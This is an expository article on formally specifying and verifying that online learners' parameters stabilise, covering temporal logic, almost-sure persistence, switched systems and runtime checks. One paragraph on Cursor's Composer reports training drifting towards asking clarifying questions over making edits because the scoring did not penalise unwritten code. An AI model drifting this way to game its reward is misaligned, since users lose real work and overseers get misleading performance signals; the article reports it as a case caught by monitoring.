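# Verifying that an online learning rule stabilises

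## Online learners, fixed controllers and temporal properties

An online learner is a system that keeps updating its parameters from incoming data after deployment. The parameters are adjustable numbers, which may be a single dose rate in an insulin pump or billions of weights in a neural network. A fixed formula, the learning rule, computes each parameter's next value from its current value and the latest data. The learner's environment is everything outside it that determines those data, including any machine it controls. A fixed controller, such as a thermostat with a factory-set threshold, also has an environment, but its parameters do not change during operation.

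People who rely on an online learner often want to know that, from some point on, its parameters will stop changing or at least stay within a stated band. Theorems in statistics and control theory describe when learning rules do this. Computer scientists use temporal logic to state such claims precisely, and have methods for proving that a system satisfies them.

### Learning before and after deployment

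Van Wesel and Goodloe (2017), in the NASA report *Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, distinguish offline learners, which train during development and then stop changing, from online learners, which learn after deployment. Many systems do both, starting with parameters from offline training and then adapting them to the place where they work.

The Omnipod 5, a wearable insulin pump for people with diabetes, is a small example of an online learner. Every five minutes its algorithm raises, lowers or pauses insulin delivery in response to glucose readings. It would be a fixed controller if it made these adjustments around a constant baseline, but the baseline also changes. According to Omnipod's guide for clinicians, the algorithm computes a new baseline, the Adaptive Rate, each time the user replaces the pump, or Pod, about every three days. It sets this baseline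 at about half of the person's recent daily insulin use, so someone who uses 50 units a day gets a baseline of about 25 units a day. The algorithm has no history for the first Pod, so it starts from the rates entered at setup and limits how much insulin it can deliver. On 29 June the FDA (2026), the US regulator of medical devices, cleared a successor, the Omnipod 6 algorithm, whose adaptive rate also takes account of the user's habits with boluses, the extra doses for meals and corrections.

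Recommender systems, which choose the videos or advertisements that a person sees, learn much faster. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes one that ByteDance built because users' interests shift too quickly for occasional retraining. The system first trains on a single pass over stored data. After deployment, training machines process user actions as they arrive, update their own copy of the parameters, and every few minutes send changes to the copy that serves users. They send only the changed entries for users and items, and refresh the rest of the network less often. The model in service therefore mixes parameters of different ages. *Memory Layer* (Na, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports a system at Meta for Instagram Reels that passes updates from training to service every 15 seconds.

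In *TAGR*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a recommender they built for live-stream advertising at the Chinese company Kuaishou, where the products on offer can change within minutes. They warn that continuous learning from rewards can destabilise training, so they make these updates only intermittently, with ordinary training on logged behaviour in between.

Language models can also learn from their users. The code editor Cursor has a model called Tab that suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025) explains in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how Tab learns from accepted and rejected suggestions. In a simplified scoring scheme, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion scores 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which is positive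 exactly when p exceeds 25%. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the same approach for Composer, Cursor's larger coding model, with a new version as often as every five hours. The team tests each version before release. Composer as a whole is an online learner because it keeps updating from its users' data, although one could also call it a series of fixed models, since its weights are constant between releases. Training once caused an unwanted parameter drift. The scoring did not penalise the model for code it had not written, so training pushed it towards asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. The share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply if the team had not noticed through monitoring and changed the scoring.

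*In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of letting a released language model keep learning is the loss of its certification, because benchmark reports, safety reviews and external sign-offs apply to one specific set of stored weights.

### The averaging learner

One very simple online learner is enough to show most of the ideas. It estimates the mean of a stream of readings and has a single parameter θ:

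next θ = θ + α(x − θ)

Here x is the latest reading and the step size α is between 0 and 1. Each update moves θ a fraction α of the way towards x. The learner has access only to the readings, which are scattered around their true mean μ.

Take μ = 10, α = ½ and a starting value of 0, and let the first three readings be 12, 9 and 10:

- 0 + ½(12 − 0) = 6
- 6 + ½(9 − 6) = 7.5
- 7.5 + ½(10 − 7.5) = 8.75

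The distance between θ and the true mean μ has shrunk from 10 to 1.25. If every reading were exactly μ, each update would multiply that distance by 1 − α. Real readings are noisy, so the next one could push θ past 10 or back down.

The three updates combine into a weighted average: 8.75 = ½·10 + ¼·9 + ⅛·12 + ⅛·0. The newest reading has the largest weight, and each older one counts half as much as the one after it. The review *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* describes the insulin pump's baseline similarly, as a decaying weighted average of daily insulin in which the last four or five Pods count most. The pump's algorithm is proprietary, so the resemblance may go no further.

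A larger step size α makes θ adapt faster but also makes it more sensitive to noise. With α = 0.1 and three readings of exactly 10, θ would climb from 0 only to 2.71, but a single outlier would also move it very little. With α = 0, θ never changes. With α = 1, each reading replaces the old value, and Na and colleagues choose this setting to overwrite the stored description of a video with the newest one. Whether θ converges to μ depends on the noise and on whether α shrinks over time.

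Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, applies the same kind of update to decisions, learning by trial and error from rewards. Van Wesel and Goodloe use the example of an automatic gearbox. A state consists of the car's speed, the engine speed and the current gear, and the possible actions are to shift up, shift down or stay. The learner keeps a table with one number Q(s, a) for each state s and action a, its estimate of the total future reward from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After an action that brings reward r and leads to state s′, it updates one entry: next Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α(r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)). The maximum runs over all actions a′ available in s′, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the entry is 2, the reward 1, the best entry in the next state 4, γ = 0.9 and α = ½. The target, r + γ·max Q(s′,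 a′), is then 1 + 0.9·4 = 4.6, and the entry moves halfway there, to 3.3. This is the averaging learner's update with the target in place of the reading x, except that the target depends on other table entries, which are also still changing. The gearbox usually takes the action with the highest entry, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random to discover better choices.

### Traces and specifications

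Proving anything about a system requires a model, which is a mathematical description of the system's possible states and of how one state leads to the next. For the averaging learner, the state can be the value of θ. The model then consists of a starting value, the learning rule, and an assumption about which readings can arrive. A trace is the infinite sequence of states that one run passes through. The readings 12, 9 and 10 produce a trace that begins 0, 6, 7.5, 8.75. Other readings produce other traces, so even this simple learner has infinitely many.

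A specification is a property that each trace either has or lacks, and verification proves that every trace of the model has it. Testing is weaker because it covers only some runs, for a limited time, and can miss one that goes wrong. A proof covers every run, but only of the model. If the model assumes readings between 8 and 12 and a broken sensor outputs 500, the proof no longer applies to the machine.

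### Always, eventually and their combinations

People often claim informally that a learner settles. Forlenza, Buckingham and colleagues (2021), in *First Outpatient Evaluation of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System*, write that the Omnipod 5's adaptation "generally stabilizes after 2–3 Pod changes or 6–9 days". This is useful to a doctor, but it doesn't specify how far the insulin rate may still move after day nine or whether it stays settled. According to Omnipod's guide, the rate follows long-term changes such as growth, puberty and ageing.

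Temporal logic removes this vagueness with two operators. Let P be a statement that is true or false of a single state, such as "θ lies between 9 and 11".

- □P, "always P", means that P holds at every moment of the trace. Logicians also write it GP. For the gearbox, "the engine never exceeds 6000 revolutions per minute" has this form.
- ◇P, "eventually P", also written FP, means that P holds at one moment at least. "The car reaches 30 metres per second" is an example.

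Combining □ and ◇ gives the two properties that matter most for learners. The persistence property ◇□P means that from some moment on, P holds forever. The recurrence property □◇P means that P holds infinitely often. *Deductive Proofs of Almost Sure Persistence and Recurrence Properties*, by Chakarov, Voronin and Sankaranarayanan, defines both formally. ◇□P requires some moment n such that P holds at every moment m ≥ n. □◇P requires that for every moment n, there is some moment m ≥ n at which P holds.

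Any trace that satisfies ◇□P also satisfies □◇P, because once P holds forever there is always a later moment at which it holds. The reverse fails. The averaging learner with α = ½ can produce all four of these traces, where P is "θ lies between 9 and 11":

| Readings | Trace of θ | □P | ◇□P | □◇P | ◇P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 forever | 10, 10, 10, 10, … | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 10 forever | 0, 5, 7.5, 8.75, 9.375, … | no | yes | yes | yes |
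| 14, 8, 6, 12, repeating | 10, 12, 10, 8, 10, … | no | no | yes | yes |
| 20 forever | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75, … | no | no | no | yes |

In the third line, the readings average exactly 10 and θ returns to 10 at every second step, but θ never settles in the band. Stabilisation is a persistence property, and it has several versions, depending on whether the parameter must stop altogether or only stay within a band.

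### Almost surely

When a system is noisy, requiring a property to hold on every trace is too strict. If a fair coin is tossed forever, the trace "tails, tails, tails, …" is possible, so "eventually heads" does not hold on every trace. But the probability of seeing no heads in n tosses is (½)ⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows. A property holds almost surely if the traces that satisfy it have total probability 1, as they do here.

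Suppose that each reading of the averaging learner is 8 or 12, with equal chance and independently of the others, and that θ starts at 10 with α = ½. On every trace θ stays between 8 and 12, since each update moves it partway towards one of those values. But persistence almost surely fails for the band between 9 and 11, because θ keeps leaving it. Three readings of 12 in a row bring θ to at least 11.5, since even from 8, the lowest possible value, it moves to 10, 11 and then 11.5. Any block of three readings has a one-in-eight chance of being 12, 12, 12, so almost surely such blocks occur infinitely often, and θ leaves the band infinitely often.

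Recurrence almost surely holds. A single reading of 8 brings θ back into the band from any value above 11, and a single 12 does the same from any value below 9, so each step from outside the band has at least an even chance of returning θ to it. If the readings alternate 8, 12, 8, 12 forever, θ runs 9, 10.5, 9.25, 10.625 and so on and never leaves the band, but this has probability zero.

Chakarov and colleagues prove the same contrast for a fixed controller that heats two adjoining rooms while it is 6 °C outside. With random disturbances of at most 0.01 either way at each step, the temperatures almost surely enter a comfortable range (17 to 22 °C in one room and 16 to 23 °C in the other) and stay there forever. This persistence property fails with stronger, normally distributed disturbances, which are unbounded. Recurrence still holds, meaning that the temperatures almost surely return infinitely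 often to a region of about 17 to 20 °C in both rooms.

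## How verifying a learner differs from verifying a fixed controller

Most methods for verifying controllers assume that the controller stays the same while it runs. An online learner breaks this assumption, but its learning rule doesn't change, so a proof can rely on that instead.

### What a proof about a fixed controller covers

Take a machine whose deviation x from its target grows by 20% per step when nothing corrects it. A controller subtracts k·x at every step, where the gain k is its only parameter:

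next x = (1.2 − k)x

With k = 0.7, each step halves the deviation x, whatever its value. The same formula applies at every step, so n steps multiply x by (½)ⁿ, and x tends to zero. The verifier therefore needs to check only one step to prove a result about every starting value and all later time.

Proofs about neural networks follow the same pattern. *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2022) gives a procedure for showing that a noisy system almost surely settles into a target region under a given controller. The procedure keeps the controller's weights fixed and trains a second network as a certificate, a function of the system's state whose step-by-step behaviour proves the property. The result holds only for those weights and the assumed model of the system. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) describe this limit for network proofs in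 general in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*.

If a learner changes k during operation, the second part of the proof fails, because the next step uses a different formula. Suppose k drifts so that the successive factors are 3/4, 8/9, 15/16, …, given by 1 − 1/t² for t = 2, 3, 4, …. Any one of these values of k, if held fixed, would bring x to zero, but in sequence they never bring it below half its starting value, because k drifts towards 0.2, where the factor is 1.

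### Parameters as part of the state

The standard remedy is to count the parameters as part of the system's state. The state then has three components: the condition x of the controlled machine, the learner's parameters θ, and the condition e of the rest of the environment. Each has its own formula, in which w stands for random noise:

- next x = f(x, θ, e, w)
- next θ = g(x, θ, e, w)
- next e = h(x, θ, e, w)

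The learning rule is g. The values of x, θ and e keep changing, but the three formulas do not, so together they describe one larger, ordinary fixed system. Its traces include the history of the parameters, so they can be used to check whether a parameter stabilises.

A simple learning rule for the machine above raises the gain as long as there is a deviation: next k = k + 0.1x². Starting from x = 1 and k = 0, the larger system runs as follows.

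| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1.2 | 1.32 | 1.26 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| k | 0 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

The deviation grows at first and then dies away, and k settles near 0.726. A verifier who required every gain to be stable by itself would have rejected this run, because x would grow forever if k stayed at 0 or 0.1. But the same rule fails from x = 10. The gain jumps to 10 and then 24.4, the controller overcorrects, and x goes from 10 to 12, then −105.6, then 2450. A proof for this learner must therefore restrict the starting state.

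In the example, adding the gain k to the state also makes stability harder to verify. With a fixed gain the machine is linear, meaning that doubling x doubles the next x, and engineers have simple, complete tests for the stability of linear systems. Those tests no longer apply to the larger system, because it multiplies one part of its state by another, k by x. In *Adaptive Feedback Control* (1987), the control theorist Karl Johan Åström treats the parameters of a self-adjusting controller as slowly changing states. His *Adaptive Control*, from the same year, describes such a controller as two loops. The inner loop contains the machine and an ordinary linear controller, while the outer loop estimates how the machine behaves and recomputes the controller's parameters. The combination is a nonlinear feedback system even when both parts of the inner loop are linear.

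### Why checking each setting separately is not enough

It is tempting to avoid the larger system by checking every setting that the learner might choose. A machine with two state variables shows why this can fail. Let the controller have two settings, A and B, which multiply the state by these matrices:

- A = [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]], so the next state is (0.5x₁ + 2x₂, 0.5x₂)
- B = [[0.5, 0], [2, 0.5]], so the next state is (0.5x₁, 2x₁ + 0.5x₂)

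Each setting is stable by itself. Starting from (0, 1), repeated use of A gives (2, 0.5), (2, 0.25), (1.5, 0.125) and (1, 0.06), and after ten steps the larger entry is 0.04. If the controller instead alternates between A and B, starting with A, the state goes from (0, 1) to (2, 0.5), (1, 4.25), (9, 2.125) and (4.5, 19.06). In the long run, every two steps multiply the state by about 4.49, the larger eigenvalue of BA = [[0.25, 1], [1, 4.25]].

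The growth comes from the terms with the factor 2. Setting A adds twice x₂ to x₁. If A stays in use, x₂ halves at each step and the additions to x₁ shrink towards zero. Switching to B before x₂ becomes small increases it again by adding a multiple of x₁.

A learning rule can easily produce this sequence. Suppose it chooses A whenever |x₂| > |x₁|, and B otherwise. Starting from (0, 1), it alternates between A and B forever and the state grows without bound. If we swap A and B in the rule, the state tends to zero from every starting point. The machine and the two settings are the same in both cases, so checking the settings alone cannot show which rule stabilises the machine.

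Slower switching also fixes the problem. The next table shows the state's long-run growth per full cycle when the controller keeps each setting for several steps.

| Steps at each setting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth factor per cycle | 4.49 | 4.12 | 2.28 | 1.01 | 0.39 |

With five steps at each setting, the temporary growth has time to fade. Hespanha and Morse proved a general result of this kind for linear systems in continuous time in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (1999). The switched system is stable if every setting is stable with a common margin and, for a large enough τ, every interval contains at most N₀ + (length of the interval)/τ switches. The constant N₀ permits occasional bursts of rapid switching, while τ limits the average rate.

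Many learners change their parameters gradually instead of jumping. The textbook condition for their stability is that the system be stable at every frozen parameter value and that the parameters change slowly enough. Liberzon and Shim's *Stability of linear systems with slow and fast time variation and switching* covers both gradual change and jumps by requiring that their total size over any interval stay below a fixed allowance plus a small multiple of the interval's length. Hill and Ilchmann's *Exponential stability of time-varying linear systems* (2009) derives similar results for discrete-time systems from a limit on the speed of change and a decay rate that all the frozen systems share. The gain that drifted towards 0.2 had no such shared rate, since its factors came arbitrarily close to 1.

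If nothing limits the speed or order of the changes, the verifier must consider every possible sequence of settings. The joint spectral radius is the fastest long-run growth per step that any sequence can produce. *Polynomial Norms* (2017) explains that the system is stable under every sequence exactly when this radius is below 1. For A and B it is at least 2.12, the square root of 4.49. But Blondel and Tsitsiklis (2000), in *The boundedness of all products of a pair of matrices is undecidable*, proved that no algorithm can determine, for every pair of matrices, whether all their products stay bounded. A learner that copies its setting from arbitrary data can produce any sequence, so no algorithm can decide boundedness for all larger systems either. Verifiers need a proof that uses the particular learning rule and what they know about its data.

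### The NASA report of 2017

Van Wesel and Goodloe were more pessimistic, writing that applying traditional static verification (proofs made before deployment) to online learners "makes little sense" because each change to the learner invalidates the earlier results. Verification therefore has to happen at runtime. Mili, Jiang and colleagues had already argued in *Towards the verification and validation of online learning systems* (2004) that traditional testing and proof cannot certify such systems, because these methods rest on assumptions that don't hold for online learners.

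Van Wesel and Goodloe divide the checks into two groups. Before deployment, engineers can check the training data and prove general properties of the algorithm, such as convergence. If learning has stopped, they can also check which action the system takes in each state and, given a model of the environment, which sequences of actions can occur. At runtime, they can recheck the entries that an update has changed, monitor the sequence of actions, and look for violations of the assumptions. Van Wesel and Goodloe also argue by induction that if the specification held at the start and every change was valid, it still holds after any number of changes.

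This induction is sound for a property of the current table of values, such as "the best-rated action in first gear is never to shift down", but not for stability over time. A controller that alternates between A and B passes a stability check at every change, yet the state still grows without bound.

They sort assumptions into four layers, concerning the environment, the platform (sensors and other hardware), the data and the algorithm. Each layer can depend on those before it, so one violation can spread. For instance, a sensor may be accurate only within a certain temperature range. In colder weather its readings become unreliable, and the learner trains on bad data and may no longer converge.

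Their worked example is the Q-learning gearbox. The learner receives a large reward, divided by the time taken, for reaching 30 metres per second, and a large penalty if it doesn't reach that speed within 40 seconds. The example has eight safety requirements, and its assumptions include slopes of at most 20%, sensor readings accurate to within 5%, and no adversary.

| Requirement | Proposed check |
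|---|---|
| R1, R2: no shift down from first gear or up from fifth | At runtime, inspect the possible actions after each update, or intercept illegal ones |
| R3, R4: engine speed at most 6000 revolutions per minute, and at least 1000 except in first gear | At runtime, predict the result of each action with a model of the car |
| R5, R6: no two shifts in immediate succession, and no shifting too quickly | At runtime, watch for forbidden sequences of actions |
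| R7, R8: guaranteed convergence, at a bounded rate | Before deployment, by a proof about the algorithm |

The first three rows depend heavily on the learner's freedom to experiment. Inspecting the table of values is enough for R1 and R2 only if the gearbox always takes the best-rated action. Because it sometimes picks an action at random, the authors suggest intercepting illegal actions instead. For R3 and R4, the learner starts without a model of the car and would have to learn one during training. The requirement would also weaken to a limit on probability, for example at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of exceeding 6000 revolutions per minute.

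Requirement R7 has a more serious problem, which is that the same example meets it by assuming it. Assumption AA1 is that the algorithm converges, on the grounds that Q-learning has a formal convergence guarantee. The authors explain that they need the assumption because the guarantee may not hold in practice, but a verification of R7 should address exactly that doubt.

They are also inconsistent about whether convergence depends on data. They classify it as independent of data, with proofs that "consider arbitrary data", but their table of dependencies lists it as depending on the data the algorithm receives. The table is right, because the averaging learner with α = ½ never settles when its readings repeat 14, 8, 6, 12. A useful proof of R7 would replace AA1 with the conditions of a convergence theorem, such as those on the step size and on how often the learner tries each action. Engineers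 could then check whether the gearbox meets them.

### Can a proof made in advance cover a learner?

The claim that static verification makes little sense is correct for proofs about particular parameter values, since a proof for k = 0.7 no longer applies once k is 0.1. But the claim is too broad if it includes proofs about the larger system, whose state includes the parameters. An update changes only that state, which the proof already allows to vary. Van Wesel and Goodloe themselves accept that traditional methods can apply to convergence proofs.

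Control theorists had produced such proofs decades earlier. *Adaptive Control of Single-Input, Single-Output Linear Systems* (1978) presents a controller that adjusts its own parameters to control a machine whose linear model is essentially unknown. The design guarantees in advance that the whole system is stable from any starting point and that the gap between the machine's output and the desired output (the tracking error) tends to zero.

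In another example, from Hespanha and Morse, a supervisor switches among m candidate controllers, each designed for a different model of the machine. It keeps a running error score for each model, in which older errors count for less. It switches to another controller only when the score of that controller's model, multiplied by 1 + h, is no higher than the current model's score. With h = 0.5, the new score must be at least a third lower. This margin keeps switching slow on average, and a larger h or a slower discounting of old errors slows it further. They prove that, with suitable choices of h and the discount rate, all signals stay bounded for any bounded noise and disturbance.

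The controller may still keep switching forever. Earlier proofs relied on showing that switching stops, but Hespanha and Morse remark that this is hardly the case when there is noise. A machine can therefore be safe even if the learner's parameters never stabilise, so safety and stabilisation need separate proofs.

These proofs give strong guarantees only under certain assumptions about the environment. The 1978 design requires the unknown machine to stay the same, and the supervisor's proof requires it to match one of the m models. Åström objects that the standard assumptions behind stability proofs for one major class of adaptive controllers are so strong that a well-designed fixed controller would do equally well. If so, those proofs mainly cover cases where a learner is unnecessary.

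A fixed controller is not always enough, as Åström's own recurring example shows. In a discrete-time version, the next state is x + b·u, where x is the current state, u is the control, and b is either 1 or −1, but nobody knows which. A fixed controller u = −k·x multiplies x by 1 − b·k at each step. Stability requires k between 0 and 2 if b = 1, and between −2 and 0 if b = −1, so no fixed gain works for both. Åström uses a continuous-time version and shows that a controller that adapts its gain can stabilise it.

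For the recommender systems and code editors described earlier, the larger system would have to include the users. Nobody has a reliable formula for how millions of people react to changed suggestions, so a proof would need assumptions broad enough to cover the ways they might react.

Zheng and colleagues propose a compromise that requires less knowledge of the learning process but also proves less about it. Engineers give each component a contract, which states what the component may assume about its inputs and what it must guarantee about its outputs. If they can show that an updated component still meets its contract, they may not need to verify the whole system again.

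### A specification that changes with time

Wei and Liu (2021), in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, apply repeated checks of this kind to a neural network that changes while in use. Let fₜ be the network at time t, Xₜ the set of inputs it may receive then, and Yₜ the set of acceptable outputs. Their time-varying specification is

fₜ(Xₜ) ⊆ Yₜ at every time t

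which means that every input allowed at time t leads to an output acceptable at time t. The verifier checks it before anyone uses the network's output. The authors contrast it with a worst-case specification for a check before deployment, under which every version of the network must map every input that could ever occur to an output that is acceptable at all times.

A worst-case specification can be impossible to meet even when the network meets each day's specification. Suppose the network is a single weight, f(x) = 2x. On Monday the inputs lie between 0 and 4 and the outputs must lie between 0 and 10. On Tuesday the inputs lie between 5 and 8 and the outputs must lie between 8 and 20. The network passes on both days, with outputs of 0 to 8 on Monday and 10 to 16 on Tuesday. The worst-case specification requires all inputs from both days to give outputs between 8 and 10, the range allowed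 on both days. No weight can achieve this, because an input of 0 always gives 0.

Part of this gap comes from the worst-case formula, which pairs inputs and limits from different days, even though Monday's inputs only ever occur with Monday's limits. A proof about the larger system could pair each day's inputs with that day's limits and establish the time-varying specification in advance, for all t. It would need a model of how the inputs, limits and weights change, and Wei and Liu consider these changes hard to describe before the data arrive.

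Checking at runtime avoids the need for such a model but gives up the long-term guarantee. A successful check covers the current network and perhaps small changes to it. If a later check fails, the system has to stop for repairs, which Wei and Liu leave to future work. A check can also be inconclusive. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes this limitation of online verification in general and recommends also verifying in advance.

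Each check must also finish before the system needs the output. Wei and Liu tested a four-layer network that predicts human motion for a robot and updates its weights at every step. An ordinary check took 11.55 seconds on average. Reusing work from earlier checks and allowing each weight to vary within a small interval cut this to 0.43 seconds. Both methods confirmed the specification for only about 93% of sampled inputs and left the rest unresolved.

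Once the verifier has confirmed the specification for every combination of weights within the intervals, it doesn't need to check again until a weight leaves its interval. For the one-weight network with Monday's limits, every weight between 1.9 and 2.1 passes because it gives outputs between 0 and 8.4. If a separate proof shows that the weight eventually enters that interval and never leaves, and Monday's limits continue to apply, this single check covers all later time. It would not be enough for a property that depends on behaviour over many steps, such as the stability of the machine that alternates between A and B.

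## Stating formally that a parameter eventually stabilises

People say that a parameter stabilises when it stops changing for good, but also when it only slows down, stays within a band or keeps returning to one. A learner can have one of these properties without the others, so anyone writing a specification has to state which one they mean.

### Six candidate properties

Let θ be the parameter, μ the value it ought to reach, and b the largest error that the user can tolerate.

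- Constant: ◇□(next θ = θ). From some moment on, no update changes θ.
- Convergent: there is a value c such that, for every ε > 0, ◇□(|θ − c| ≤ ε).
- Near some value: there is a value r such that ◇□(|θ − r| ≤ b).
- Near the target: ◇□(|θ − μ| ≤ b).
- Returning to the target: □◇(|θ − μ| ≤ b).
- Near the target by a deadline: |θ − μ| ≤ b at every step from step T on, where T is a stated number.

A constant parameter is convergent, and a convergent parameter stays near some value, however small b is. A parameter that meets a deadline stays near the target and therefore returns to it. But a convergent parameter may converge to a value far from μ. The next table shows that a parameter can have some of the first five properties without the others, using μ = 10 and b = 1.

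| Trace of θ | Constant | Convergent | Near some value | Near 10 | Returning to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 5, 10, 10, 10, … | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 0, 5, 7.5, 8.75, 9.375, … | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 12, 10, 9.33, 10, 10.4, … | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 0, 3, 4.5, 5.25, 5.625, … | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| 10, 12, 10, 8, repeating | no | no | no | no | yes |

The second trace is the averaging learner with α = ½ and readings of exactly 10. θ comes within 1 of the target after four updates and within 0.1 after seven, but never reaches it. For every ε > 0, θ eventually stays within ε of the target, but the number of updates this takes depends on ε, and no single number works for them all. On a computer, rounding can make θ stop changing. If θ is rounded to two decimal places, it reaches 10.00 after ten updates and stays there. If the computer always rounds down,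 θ sticks at 9.99.

In the third trace, the learner uses step size 1/t for the t-th reading, so θ is the plain average of all readings so far. The readings come in blocks that double in length: one 12, two 8s, four 12s, eight 8s and so on. The t-th update moves θ by at most 4/t, yet θ swings between about 9.33 and 10.67 forever, so updates that shrink towards zero do not prove convergence. The fourth trace comes from a sensor that reads 4 too low.

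A specification must also name the quantity that is supposed to settle. Chakarov and colleagues call a property that holds for every ε, as in the definition of convergence, strong persistence. In one of their examples, two variables x and y look unstable outside a small region, but x − y almost surely tends to zero.

### Unknown values and deadlines

In ordinary temporal logic, a formula can compare θ with constants chosen in advance, but it cannot express "there is a value r". One way round this is to compare θ's values at different times, because θ eventually stays within b of some value exactly when, from some moment on, no two of its values differ by more than 2b.

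Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic*, use a richer logic that does allow "there is a value r". Their example combines an unknown value with a deadline. Whenever a switch turns on, at time t, a signal f must come within 0.5 of some value r in at most 10 time units and then stay there for 8 more:

∃r ∃c ∈ [0, 10] ∀d ∈ [0, 8]: |f(t + c + d) − r| ≤ 0.5

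They also score how well a signal meets this requirement. They take the 8-unit window starting before the deadline in which f varies least, and subtract half of f's range there from 0.5. In one of their traces, f varies between 1.75 and 3 in that window. The best choice of r is the midpoint, 2.375, and the score is 0.5 − 0.625 = −0.125, so even there f goes outside the band by up to 0.125.

This formula can be checked 18 time units after the switch turns on, whereas no finite record can show whether ◇□P holds. However, the formula does not restrict f after the 8 units end.

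### On every trace, almost surely, or with probability p

All six properties describe a single trace, so the specification must also identify which traces need to have them. Chakarov and colleagues give a random walk that illustrates the options. The state x lies between 0 and 1 and starts at, say, 0.3. Each step replaces x with either x² or 2x − x², with equal probability.

- Settling near 0 or 1 does not happen on every trace. If chance happens to pick x² whenever x is at least ½ and 2x − x² otherwise, x runs 0.3, 0.51, 0.26, 0.45, 0.70 and stays between 0.25 and 0.75 forever.
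- Such traces have probability zero. Chakarov and colleagues prove that ◇□(x ≤ 0.05 or x ≥ 0.95) holds almost surely.
- ◇□(x ≥ 0.95) holds with probability 0.3. The average of x² and 2x − x² is x, so the expected value of x remains 0.3 at every step. Since x ends up close to 0 or 1, it must end up close to 1 on 30% of runs.

Here nobody can know in advance which value x will settle near, which is why a specification may need the unknown r.

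*Weak vs. Self vs. Probabilistic Stabilization* (2007) lists similar options for computer systems that must recover from any starting state. Self-stabilisation requires every run to reach a set of good states, probabilistic stabilisation requires runs to do so with probability 1, and weak stabilisation requires only that at least one possible run does. Weak stabilisation guarantees far too little for most users of a learner, because the one good run may have probability zero, like the alternating readings of 8 and 12 that kept the averaging learner in its band. All three definitions also require that a run starting from a good state satisfies the specification from then on. Persistence is more lenient because it allows the random walk to leave its target region, for example by stepping from 0.04 to 0.078, as long as this happens only finitely often.

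A guarantee that something will almost surely happen need not give a useful bound on when it will happen. Abate and Ichtchenko (2026) describe a casino where a gambler starts with $1 and wins or loses $1 on each toss of a fair coin. The gambler can borrow without limit, but while in debt wins each toss with probability only (1 − ε)/2. A gambler who owes $w gets back to zero with probability ((1 − ε)/(1 + ε))ʷ. With ε = 0.2, that is 67% for a debt of $1 and 1.7% for a debt of $10. The gambler almost surely ends up in debt forever, but the expected time before a solvent gambler first falls into debt is infinite.

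If ◇□P holds almost surely, then for every probability p below 1 there is a step T after which P holds forever with probability at least p. Proving that T exists doesn't show how large it is.

A high probability at each separate step is weaker still. Suppose θ is outside its band at step t with probability 1/t, independently of other steps. At step 1000 it is inside with probability 99.9%. But the chance that it stays inside from step 1001 to step 2000 is only ½, as it is from 2001 to 4000 and for every later doubling. So θ almost surely leaves infinitely often. If the probability is 1/t² instead, θ stays inside from step 1001 onwards with probability 1000/1001.

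### Stabilising is not learning

A learner with step size 0 never changes its parameter, so it stabilises in the strongest sense but learns nothing. Step sizes that shrink too fast cause a less obvious version of this failure. Let μ = 1, let θ start at 0, and let every reading be exactly 1. With step sizes 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, …, θ takes the values 0, 0.25, 0.333, 0.375, 0.4, …. Each update multiplies the remaining distance to μ by 1 minus the step size, which gives the same factors as for the machine with the drifting gain, 3/4, 8/9, 15/16, …. Their product tends to ½, so θ converges to 0.5 instead of 1, even though every reading is exact. With step sizes 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, …, the distance after n updates is 1/(n + 1), which tends to zero.

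A monitor that checked only the size of the updates would report success in both cases. The specification therefore needs an accuracy clause, such as ◇□(|θ − μ| ≤ ε) for every ε > 0. The learner isn't given μ, so the clause must hold for every possible value of μ. Otherwise, a learner that always outputs 0.5 would pass when μ is 0.5.

### Policies can settle while values only converge

When a learner makes decisions, the user may care more about its choices than about the numbers it learns. Suppose that in some state of the Q-learning gearbox, the true values are 5.0 for staying in gear, 4.6 for shifting up and 3.0 for shifting down. The gap between the best action and the next best is Δ = 0.4. Once every table entry remains less than Δ/2 = 0.2 from its true value, the entry for staying in gear is always above 4.8 and the other two are always below it, so staying in gear keeps the highest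 entry even if all three numbers keep moving.

*A Statistical Analysis of Polyak-Ruppert Averaged Q-learning* (2021) proves this for all states at once, with Δ as the smallest gap in any state. If each state has a single best action, Δ is positive. The greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest entry, then eventually stops changing as the values converge. If two actions tie for best in some state, Δ is 0 and the greedy policy may switch between them forever, though both are equally good.

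For example, *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) studies a learner that estimates the probability of reaching a target state in systems where every run almost surely ends. The paper proves that the estimates almost surely converge to the true probabilities and that the learned policy's performance converges to the optimum. Because a finite system has only finitely many policies that pick one action per state, the performance must equal the optimum from some point on. The learner's own actions never settle completely, because it keeps trying random actions with a fixed probability while it trains.

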